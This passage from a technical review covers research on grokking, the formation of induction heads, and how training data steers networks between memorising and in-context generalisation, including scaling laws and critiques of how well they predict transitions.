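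These experiments are stronger evidence for prediction than the progress measures, because the theory came before the new behaviour was observed. Varma and colleagues predicted that a boundary exists and that it does not depend on the strength of weight decay. They had to estimate its position from experiments, and their theory did not explain why the delay grows so quickly as the dataset shrinks. The theory also does not fully explain grokking without weight decay, as in the division run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient solutions, though more weakly. Other researchers explain grokking through the geometry of the loss, using singular learning theory.

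### Maps of training settings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, drew some of the first transition maps for these tasks. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, and the weight decay of one part of the network. They then sorted the runs into four groups by when accuracy first passed 90%:

- *Comprehension*: training and test accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, less than 1,000 steps apart.
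- *Grokking*: both pass within 100,000 steps, at least 1,000 steps apart.
- *Memorisation*: only training accuracy passes.
- *Confusion*: neither passes.

On these maps, grokking occupied a region between comprehension and memorisation. Liu and colleagues concluded that it probably comes from badly chosen settings. The region's exact edges depend on their cutoffs, since a run with a gap of 900 steps counts as comprehension and one with 1,100 counts as grokking.

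They also calculated a boundary on the data axis from the training examples alone. Their simplified network represented each number from 0 to 9 as a point and added the points before computing an answer. Suppose the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3. Both sums equal 4, so a network that gets both right will tend to arrange its points so that those of 0 and 4 add up to the same position as those of 1 and 3. With enough such pairs, only evenly spaced points on a line satisfy every restriction, and the network can then answer sums it wasn't trained on. They calculated that this change would occur when the training set contained about 40% of the possible sums, and trained networks changed at about that fraction.

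Unusually, this calculation needs no measurements from a trained network. It does require knowing which arrangement of points solves the task, and Liu and colleagues had built addition into the network. Nobody can write down the corresponding arrangement for most of a language model's abilities.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, mapped error against dataset size and weight norm, a single number for the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). With small datasets, networks could fit the training examples at any norm above a certain value, w_c, but generalised well only near w_c. A network that starts at a much larger norm, w₀, quickly fits its training data and then waits for weight decay to shrink its weights. If weight decay of strength γ is the only pressure on them, the wait is roughly

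t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ,

so halving the weight decay should double the delay. Experiments on a small artificial task confirmed this relationship.

Liu and colleagues used the maps to produce grokking on tasks where it doesn't normally appear. They cut a training set of handwritten digits from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the network's initial weights, and test accuracy then rose long after training accuracy. They found weaker delays with film reviews, and a delayed drop in test loss on a task about molecules. They also nearly eliminated grokking in arithmetic by holding the weight norm low. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) removed the delay by first training a smaller, weaker network and giving its input embeddings (the vectors that represent each symbol) to the larger network as a starting point. The delay therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the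 task, and a boundary on the training-time axis may move whenever developers change that recipe.

### Estimating the delay in advance

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a warning signal that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. They noticed that the training loss oscillated early in runs that later generalised. For many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, they compared the strength of these oscillations over the first 400 steps with test accuracy after 10,000 steps. In one run, the network had memorised its training data before step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would have come thousands of steps before generalisation.

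Notsawo and colleagues' main evidence is a resemblance between a chart of early oscillations and a chart of final accuracy. This doesn't establish how often the oscillations would wrongly predict generalisation. Higher learning rates also strengthened the oscillations without necessarily leading to generalisation. The researchers counted every run that generalised as grokking, with or without a long delay, so the signal concerns whether a network will generalise rather than when. For the timing, they fitted a curve in which the number of steps falls as a power of the share of data used for training.

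More recent work tries to control the timing directly. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks on modular addition and recorded the weight norm when grokking occurred. For a given task size and strength of weight decay, this norm varied by only 1–2% when they changed the share of data used for training from 30% to 65%. This seemed to support the idea that a network must reach a critical norm before it can generalise.

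To test that idea, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value. The networks generalised at every norm in the main experiment, but took much longer at higher ones:

| Norm, relative to the critical value | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Over most of this range the delay grew exponentially, roughly doubling whenever the norm rose by a tenth of the critical value. The growth rate was similar for four task sizes. An eightfold change in learning rate had a smaller effect, changing the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. The team had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, because no network at the highest norm generalised within 20,000 steps. In this experiment, most of these networks generalised when given 30,000 steps.

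A follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), narrowed the explanation. Larger weights also enlarge the raw scores (logits) that a network converts into probabilities, which makes it more confident. Truong held the norm high but divided the logits by a constant to return them to their usual scale. This removed 83% of the extra delay at one task size and 89% at another. With squared error as the loss function, the norm had about half as large an effect and acted through a different mechanism. A monitor that tracked only the norm would therefore be tracking a proxy for whatever affects the delay more directly.

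The results suggest a way to forecast grokking. In ordinary training with weight decay, the norm first rises and then falls towards a value that is nearly constant for a given setup. *Omnigrok*'s formula and a companion theory to the 2026 experiments, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), both make the delay proportional to the logarithm of a ratio between the starting and final norms. Someone who knew the final value could watch the norm fall and estimate the step at which the network would generalise. But they would need to get that value from an earlier run that grokked with the same architecture, task size and weight decay.

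Such a forecast is unlikely to work for large language models. Most of them use normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the size of many weights no longer determines the size of the output. When Truong and colleagues added one common form, layer normalisation, to a small transformer, the total norm at grokking was no longer constant, and holding parts of it fixed had only weak effects. They also acknowledge reports of grokking without weight decay in networks whose norm was rising. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model mathematically and finds that the delay depends jointly on the initial parameters, the strength of the pattern in the data, regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay) and the number of examples relative to the number of input dimensions. Even after this model has learned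 the useful feature almost perfectly, remaining irrelevant features can keep its test accuracy low.

### Looking for grokking in language-model pretraining

Language-model pretraining differs from these experiments in the ways that matter most for grokking. A small arithmetic network trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, but a language model trains on most of its text about once. Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both found that the delay disappears when the training set is large enough. Varma and colleagues say their account requires a clear gap between a memorising solution and a general one, while a language model combines many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and speed of learning.

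Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They found no single delayed jump across the data. But when they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, they found that the model began to answer the questions correctly some time after it had memorised the texts. This lag was longer for texts memorised later.

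Each layer of OLMoE has many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Li and colleagues found that after the model had memorised a set of texts, the sequences of experts it used for different texts became more similar. This similarity and a related measure correlated strongly with benchmark scores, and they propose using both to monitor generalisation during pretraining, which would take almost no extra computation.

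The case for grokking here is weak. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy must jump at that checkpoint, even if the model improves gradually overall. Only the lag between memorisation and this jump is informative, and ten checkpoints give only a coarse measure of it. Li and colleagues also define memorisation using the final loss, which is unknown until the run ends. They note that a text's loss can settle before the model has trained on it, in which case a low loss reflects generalisation rather than memory. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the changes.

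Muckatira and colleagues tried to recreate the original division into training and test examples. They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100. They tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs where the other sentence was ungrammatical. They then divided the pairs by whether the phrase that determines grammaticality, such as a subject with its verb, appeared word for word in the training text. On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs whose phrase appeared in the training text than on the other pairs. The gap was larger than in most of 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs.

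This is better evidence of a lag, though the lag may have a simpler cause than grokking. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which would make them easier from the start, and random divisions don't control for that. A phrase also counted as part of the training text if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had begun to get it right. The researchers chose grammatical patterns that the models learned neither too early nor too late, and they dropped a sixth pattern that showed no lag. The remaining five therefore can't show how common such lags are.

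Muckatira and colleagues also compared the models' attention heads at step 100 with those at the checkpoint where accuracy on the unseen phrases reached 80%. After generalisation, a few heads connected the deciding word to the earlier word it depends on, such as a verb to its subject. The comparison links the heads to the ability, but doesn't establish whether the heads changed first.

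## Induction heads: when language models learn to copy from context

Induction heads are attention heads that let a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in its prompt. Their formation is probably the most closely studied internal transition in language models. It happens in ordinary pretraining, unlike grokking in small networks, and researchers have a formula that estimates its timing from two training settings.

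Suppose a prompt reads A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, and the model must predict what comes next. An induction circuit arrives at C in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of C now also holds the information that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second B, with this added information at every earlier position. It finds a match at C, attends to that position and raises the probability of C.

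Induction heads follow a simple rule: if B was followed by C earlier in the text, predict C when B appears again. The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It normally needs two layers, because a head's attention to a position depends only on what that position and the current one contain. A previous-token head in an earlier layer must first copy information about B into the position of C. This makes the previous-token head an obvious candidate for an early warning that induction heads may form.

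### A transition in ordinary pretraining

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analyses 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters to explain in-context learning, a model's use of information in its prompt to predict better without any change to its parameters. The paper's score for in-context learning is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that uses context well has a lower loss later in the text, so its score is negative.

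In models with more than one layer, the gap between the losses at positions 50 and 500 grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues placed the change between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump where the model improved visibly faster. One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump and never developed much in-context learning.

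The models' predictions changed as a copying rule would suggest. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The two changes could still have had a common cause. Perhaps the models were learning to combine heads from different layers, which would make several mechanisms possible at once. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A head normally compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In their "smeared key" models, each key was a blend of a position's own key and the one before it:

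new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. The blend supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training also eliminated almost all in-context learning, as measured by the score.

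The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from these models, and they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, most at double the training step of the previous one. The checkpoints were too far apart to show whether the heads or the behaviour changed first. They also trained each model only once, and they note that all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The common window could therefore have come from the shared training setup.

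### Placing the transition before training starts

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied which settings move the window. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, saving 30 checkpoints per run. They varied the batch size (the number of text sequences the model processes before each parameter update) and the context length (the number of tokens in each sequence). For the smallest model, batch sizes ranged from 4 to 512 and context lengths from 4 to 2,048. They also analysed six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

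To detect the heads, they showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. They measured how much attention each head gave, during the second pass, to the token that had followed the current one in the first. Over training, the best head's score stays flat, climbs steeply and levels off. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three connected straight lines to this curve and took the first joint, where the climb begins, as the emergence point. They left out models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which never formed induction heads. The remaining 35 models gave this relation between batch size B, context length C and the number of training steps:

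steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Each step covers B × C tokens, so the number of tokens at which the heads form is

N ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Pythia uses a batch size of B = 1,024 and a context length of C = 2,048. The three factors are about 574,000, 79 and 18. Their product is about 0.8 billion tokens, or roughly step 390 of 143,000. Doubling the batch size cuts steps by 23% but raises tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts steps by 35% and raises tokens by 30%.

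Model size had no significant effect (p = 0.966). The 95% confidence interval still allows a nearly twofold difference between the smallest and largest models, so the result rules out a strong effect but not a moderate one. On a map of training time against model size, the boundary would be close to a straight line at a fixed step. A developer could then locate the transition in a small model and expect it at about the same step in a large one trained with the same settings.

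Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this figure overstates how well the law predicts. Tokens per step vary about 4,000-fold among the 35 models, and both counts include that factor, so they would correlate strongly even if the law predicted steps poorly. A better test is to predict steps for models left out of the fit. Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the law to 28 models and used it to predict the other seven, and these predictions explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. Even this test is fairly easy, because the six Pythia models share one configuration, and a held-out Pythia model would nearly always have had others among the 28.

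Aoyama and colleagues also trained six configurations with three random seeds each. The seeds agreed well, with standard deviations of about 2% to 16%. Setting their average results beside the law shows how far off it can be, even for configurations that were part of the original fit:

| Batch size | Context length | Steps according to the law | Measured steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
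| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The gains from longer contexts and larger batches also level off. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the measured steps by only about 11%, while the law predicts 35%. Quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512 cut them by 16%, while the law predicts 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the law may hold only until these benefits run out. Beyond that point, longer contexts could even delay the formation of induction heads, because the model has to find the right earlier token among more candidates.

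Olsson and colleagues' small models allow a rough check of the law outside the range it was fitted on. They had a context length of 8,192 and processed about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch size of about 128. The law puts the transition at about 0.37 billion tokens, but it came at 1 to 3 billion. The long context may explain part of the gap. The learning rate, which the law doesn't include, may also contribute. Olsson and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, whereas Aoyama and colleagues did so over only 10 million.

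By contrast, a theoretical result suggests that induction heads take longer to emerge when the context is longer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that sees a list of labelled items and must recall the label of one of them. They proved that, under their assumptions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, three of these formed the induction head: one linked each label to its item, one matched the query to the right label, and one produced the output. In a model restricted to these three, the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context quadruples this time.

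Both results can be right because the tasks differ. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the model learns only from its answer to the final query, so a longer list adds wrong candidates but no training signal. In ordinary text, the model learns from every token, and a longer context also contains more repetition. A developer can't apply an exponent from one kind of training to another without checking whether the extra wrong candidates or the extra training signal has the larger effect.

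The law meets one demanding condition for a forecast, since a developer can use it before training starts to calculate when the transition will occur. But it predicts the same step for every run with the same batch size and context length. For Pythia, that is about step 390 for every seed, although Baherwani and colleagues' runs with different seeds learned to repeat a string at widely different times. The law also applies to only one mechanism, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether the timing of other transitions is similarly independent of model size.

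Even for simple copying, the head and the behaviour can appear at different points in training. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate equation for when models began to choose the correct token in the repeated random sequence. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the equations give about step 2,800 for the start of the heads and about step 9,200 for the rise in accuracy. At Pythia's settings, they give about steps 390 and 450, a gap too small to trust given the errors in both fits.

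Much of the longer lead comes from how predictions are scored. Accuracy counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first among about 50,000. In the first example, the correct token's average rank begins to improve at about step 3,400, soon after the heads start to form. An internal measurement would give thousands of steps of warning before accuracy rises, but a smoother measure of the output would give nearly as much.

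### Whether the heads form at all

The law assumes that the training text contains enough repetition. Aoyama and colleagues described repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

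They then trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text, which they generated from the word-pair (bigram) statistics of real text while controlling both numbers. Induction heads formed only when the two were high enough in combination. The fitted boundary was

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

At a frequency of 0.5, the text needs a reliability of about 0.20 for the fitted head score to reach one half. The required reliability rises to about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and about 0.89 at 0.01. Weaker heads appeared somewhat below these thresholds. Reliability mattered more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5 produced induction heads, while text with the two values swapped did not, although both contain the same number of repeated pairs.

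This boundary does not transfer directly to real text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is about 0.17 and the average reliability about 0.07. At that frequency, the fitted curve would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on such stretches did form induction heads. One likely reason is that the artificial text spreads repetition evenly over all tokens, while real text concentrates it in names and set phrases, where copying is useful. Aoyama and colleagues say they don't know how realistic their even spread is.

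In further experiments, researchers selected real text with more or fewer repeated pairs. This changed how steeply the heads' scores rose but did not significantly move the emergence point. When only 30% of the text sequences contained a repeated pair, no heads formed. In fully artificial languages near the boundary, heads formed only when a few words were very common, as in natural language, and words fell into categories whose members behaved alike. A map of induction heads therefore needs a data axis as well as the two settings in the law, but researchers have measured that axis well only for artificial text.

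### Gradual parts behind a sharp change

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined why induction heads appear so suddenly. Part of their motivation was that in-context learning can fade with further training. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each with a label, and then repeated one of the characters for the network to label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the right one in the context. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, with 50% accuracy, then improved rapidly to almost 100%.

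All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour, and their contributions were additive. The strongest head could reach about 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together could do the same. Removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one second-layer head switched on. These networks learned the task later, which suggests that spare heads speed up the transition. This need not conflict with the law, which does not depend on model size, because even the smallest models Aoyama and colleagues trained had eight heads per layer.

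Singh and colleagues looked for the parts of the circuit using a method they call clamping, in which they held some of the network's computations at their finished state from the start of training and watched the rest develop. The results pointed to three parts: looking up and copying the previous token, matching the current token to that information, and copying the label to the output. When the other parts were already in place, matching and label copying each improved fairly smoothly, with no long plateau. The sharp change appeared when the parts had to develop together.

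A simple model explains the delay by assuming that performance depends on the product of the three parts' strengths. Performance then stays low until all three are fairly strong, much as an exact-match score does on a long answer. Strengthening one part also barely reduces the loss while the other two are weak, so training strengthens each part only slowly at first. As each part gets stronger, training strengthens the others faster, and the plateau ends quickly.

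Different features of the data also delay different parts. Adding more kinds of character delayed only matching, while adding more labels delayed only copying. Singh and colleagues infer that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models. The law has no term for vocabulary size either, and nearly all the models used to derive it had vocabularies of similar size.

Each isolated part learned much faster than the whole circuit, so they suggest that researchers could test how a change in the data affects the timing without waiting for the full transition. This would use knowledge of the model's internals for forecasting, but researchers would already need to know the circuit, because clamping supplies the finished version of every part except the one under study.

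### Other heads that carry few-shot learning

Predicting when induction heads form helps anticipate behaviour only if important behaviour depends on them. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls later in a text. Many people use the term to mean few-shot learning, where the model completes a new example of a task after seeing several worked ones in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two abilities depend on different heads.

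Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To identify function vector heads, they took a head's average output on prompts with correct examples and inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers. If this raised the probability of the correct answer, the head carried information about the task. They then removed each kind of head from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

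Removing function vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. Removing induction heads appeared to reduce it too, but some heads serve as both types. With the strongest function vector heads left in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The loss-based score instead depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference narrowed as models grew.

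The two kinds of head also develop differently. Across eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models, induction heads strengthened sharply at around step 1,000. This is later than the law's prediction of step 390, but the law predicts when the rise begins, and eight checkpoints give only a rough estimate of its timing. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of them had behaved like induction heads earlier, but no head changed in the other direction.

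Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads. If so, induction heads would be a precursor that appears about 15,000 steps earlier. The order of events alone cannot establish this, and Yin and Steinhardt did not test whether function vector heads still form when induction heads are blocked during training. Some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads began to form and then improved gradually, so there was no later jump to predict.

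The comparison across sizes shows a risk in using small models to anticipate large ones. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot learning, so a researcher who studied only that model could reasonably have chosen to track the formation of induction heads. The law might then have predicted fairly well when those heads would form in a much larger model, but been little help in predicting how good that model would become at few-shot tasks.

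## How training data decides which solution a network learns

Training data often allows more than one solution. A network that has to label a picture can store the label in its parameters or copy the label from an example earlier in the prompt, much as an induction head does. If both methods work during training, training accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses. Researchers therefore build tasks with known solutions, vary one property of the data, and test the trained networks on prompts where the solutions give different answers.

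### Copying from the prompt or recalling from memory

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy the label instead. Natural text is also bursty. A rare name, for example, may occur several times in one document and almost never elsewhere.

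Two tests showed whether the network was copying labels from the prompt or recalling them from memory. In the first, it saw new characters whose labels changed from sequence to sequence, so only copying could beat chance. In the second, it had to label a familiar character that was missing from the prompt, so only memory could help.

When training included more bursty sequences, the networks copied better and recalled worse. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Copying emerged only when the data had both bursty sequences and many rare characters. Most networks were good at copying or recall, but not both.

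The exception came from data in which a few characters were common and most were rare. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the item with rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one. A single network trained with this skew memorised the common characters and could still copy labels for new ones. Networks trained with no skew only copied, and those trained with a stronger skew lost the ability to copy. The effect of the data also depends on the architecture, since recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, never copied above chance on the same kind of data.

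Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. Copying accuracy peaked, and the ability then slowly disappeared while recall improved. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the change.

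The decline is surprising because copying already solved the training task. Singh and colleagues suspect that attention can't match the current drawing to an earlier one perfectly, because it always gives some weight to other positions. Memorising the labels would then eventually give a slightly lower loss.

Several changes to the data delayed the decline. When the researchers held the total number of drawings at 256,000, many characters with few drawings each preserved copying better than few characters with many drawings each. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, but at an exponent of 2 copying never appeared. A moderate penalty on large parameters, known as weight decay, seemed to prevent the decline, at least within the length of the runs. Weight decay also favours the general solution in grokking, though in that case the network moves from memorising to generalising.

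Singh and colleagues used two seeds and did not test large language models. They suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language may explain why nobody had reported such a decline in those models.

### How many tasks a network memorises

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks instead. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with an input x (also eight numbers) and an output

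y = w·x + noise,

where w·x means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of M lists before training and generated fresh examples from them throughout.

They compared the network's predictions with two strategies:

- The memorising strategy stores all M lists and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. The weight is proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the list's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A list with an error of 1 gets about seven times the weight of a list with an error of 2.
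- The general strategy is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples in the prompt. It doesn't use the stored lists, so it also works on new tasks.

With up to 64 tasks, the main network, which had eight layers, closely matched the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its error on new ones fell smoothly. The effect of further training, however, changed sharply between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more training on the same tasks moved the network towards memorising, while above it more training moved the network towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, but is measured in tasks rather than examples.

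A smaller network, with four layers and half the width, had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Lengthening the lists from 8 to 16 and then to 32 numbers roughly doubled the threshold each time.

The smaller network also shows how an extrapolation can fail near a threshold. When trained on few tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and then back towards memorising. The training step at which it came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. Above 1,024 tasks, this trend broke down and the networks kept approaching ridge regression for all 2 million steps. Extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a turn back towards memorising within that time.

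### More than two strategies on one map

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and the training data came from between 4 and 2,048 different chains. The team identified four strategies, which differ in what they take from the prompt and whether they use stored chains:

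| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the training chains that best fit the prompt | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
| Estimates the next state from the prompt alone | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |

Bigram retrieval works best on chains seen in training, while bigram inference works best on new ones. To tell which strategy a network used, Park and colleagues shuffled the prompt, which removes information about order but preserves how often each state appears. They also checked whether the network's predictions were closer to the training chains than to a random set of other chains.

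On the map of training steps against number of chains, networks trained on few chains used retrieval and networks trained on many used inference. With an intermediate number, networks started with retrieval, switched to inference and slowly returned to retrieval. Prompt length also affected which strategy dominated, so the same trained network can fall in different regions of the map when given prompts of different lengths.

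Park and colleagues then described each checkpoint as a weighted mixture of the four strategies. They estimated the weights on familiar chains only and used them to predict performance on new chains. The predictions reproduced both a sudden improvement and a later decline, neither of which was visible in the training loss, which changed smoothly. However, each prediction was for the same checkpoint used to estimate the weights, so the method gave no advance warning of these changes.

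The boundaries also moved when the team changed the network or the task. Quadrupling the network's width raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference sixteenfold, to 1,024. With only two states per chain, memorising became so easy that bigram inference almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains. A different position encoding changed the order in which the strategies appeared.

Model size doesn't always have the same effect. Both Park and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks tended to need more varied data before they stopped memorising. Singh and colleagues found that wider networks kept the ability to copy for longer, and that depth had no consistent effect. They attribute the effect of width to reduced competition between copying and recall for space inside the network. A developer who has mapped one task at small sizes can't assume that the boundary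 for another task will move the same way as models grow.

### Calculating the boundary

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues derived an equation for where such a boundary falls. They studied linear regression, a labelling task, and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and estimates the share of each type. For each task they could write down the best memorising strategy and the best general one. They described the network's predictions as a weighted average of the two, with the weight on memorising equal to 1/(1 + e^−η), where

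η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C.

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training data. C is the extra complexity of memorising, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. A fitted exponent, β, controls how strongly complexity counts, and two more fitted constants, α and γ, set how quickly training shifts weight between the strategies. The two strategies have equal weight when η is 0, and memorising has 88% of the weight when η is 2.

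Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network uses the simpler, general strategy. As N grows, the lower loss of memorising matters more and eventually outweighs its complexity. The switch comes at

N* = (C / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks increase C, because the memorising strategy has more to store. They can also reduce ΔL, because the two strategies make more similar predictions. If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so extra tasks that double C and halve ΔL make the switch come 16 times later. On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found reflects how quickly the delay grows with the number of tasks. A network above the threshold may not have trained for long enough to switch.

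The team fitted the three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs, then predicted the outputs of networks at other combinations of training time and number of tasks. They repeated this for 72 maps with different network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. The predictions explained 97% of the variation on average in linear regression, and matched the networks' answers 92% of the time in the labelling task. The equation also reproduced the boundaries on the maps, although the team had not fitted it to them directly. This is the best evidence among these studies that researchers can calculate a boundary for conditions they didn't use in fitting.

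The equation also predicts that the time until the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. Experiments with the urn task confirmed this, but the last two measured switches departed from the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than expected. The team links this to its schedule for lowering the learning rate. These misses matter because they fall at the end of the curve that a forecaster would want to extend.

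The fitted constants also change with network size. The complexity exponent β fell exponentially as the networks became wider, which means wider networks memorised more readily. A forecaster could extend this trend to a width nobody had trained and test the resulting boundary. The forecaster would still have to specify the competing strategies first, and Wurgaft and colleagues applied the method only where two strategies explained nearly all of the behaviour. Singular learning theory offers a related account of fading solutions, based on the geometry of the loss.

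### When separate facts connect

A network may also change abruptly because its training examples have become connected enough to reveal a general rule. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, using an artificial language of 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. An entity could have only the properties its class allowed, much as a person can walk but a telephone cannot. The training data paired each entity with only 15% of its allowed properties. A small transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences from given words.

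The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects can go together, and its performance on unscrambling jumped shortly afterwards. For much longer, its accuracy at matching descriptions to entities stayed near 15%, about what it could achieve by memorising pairs, then began to climb towards 30–35%. By then it was producing valid pairs it had never seen.

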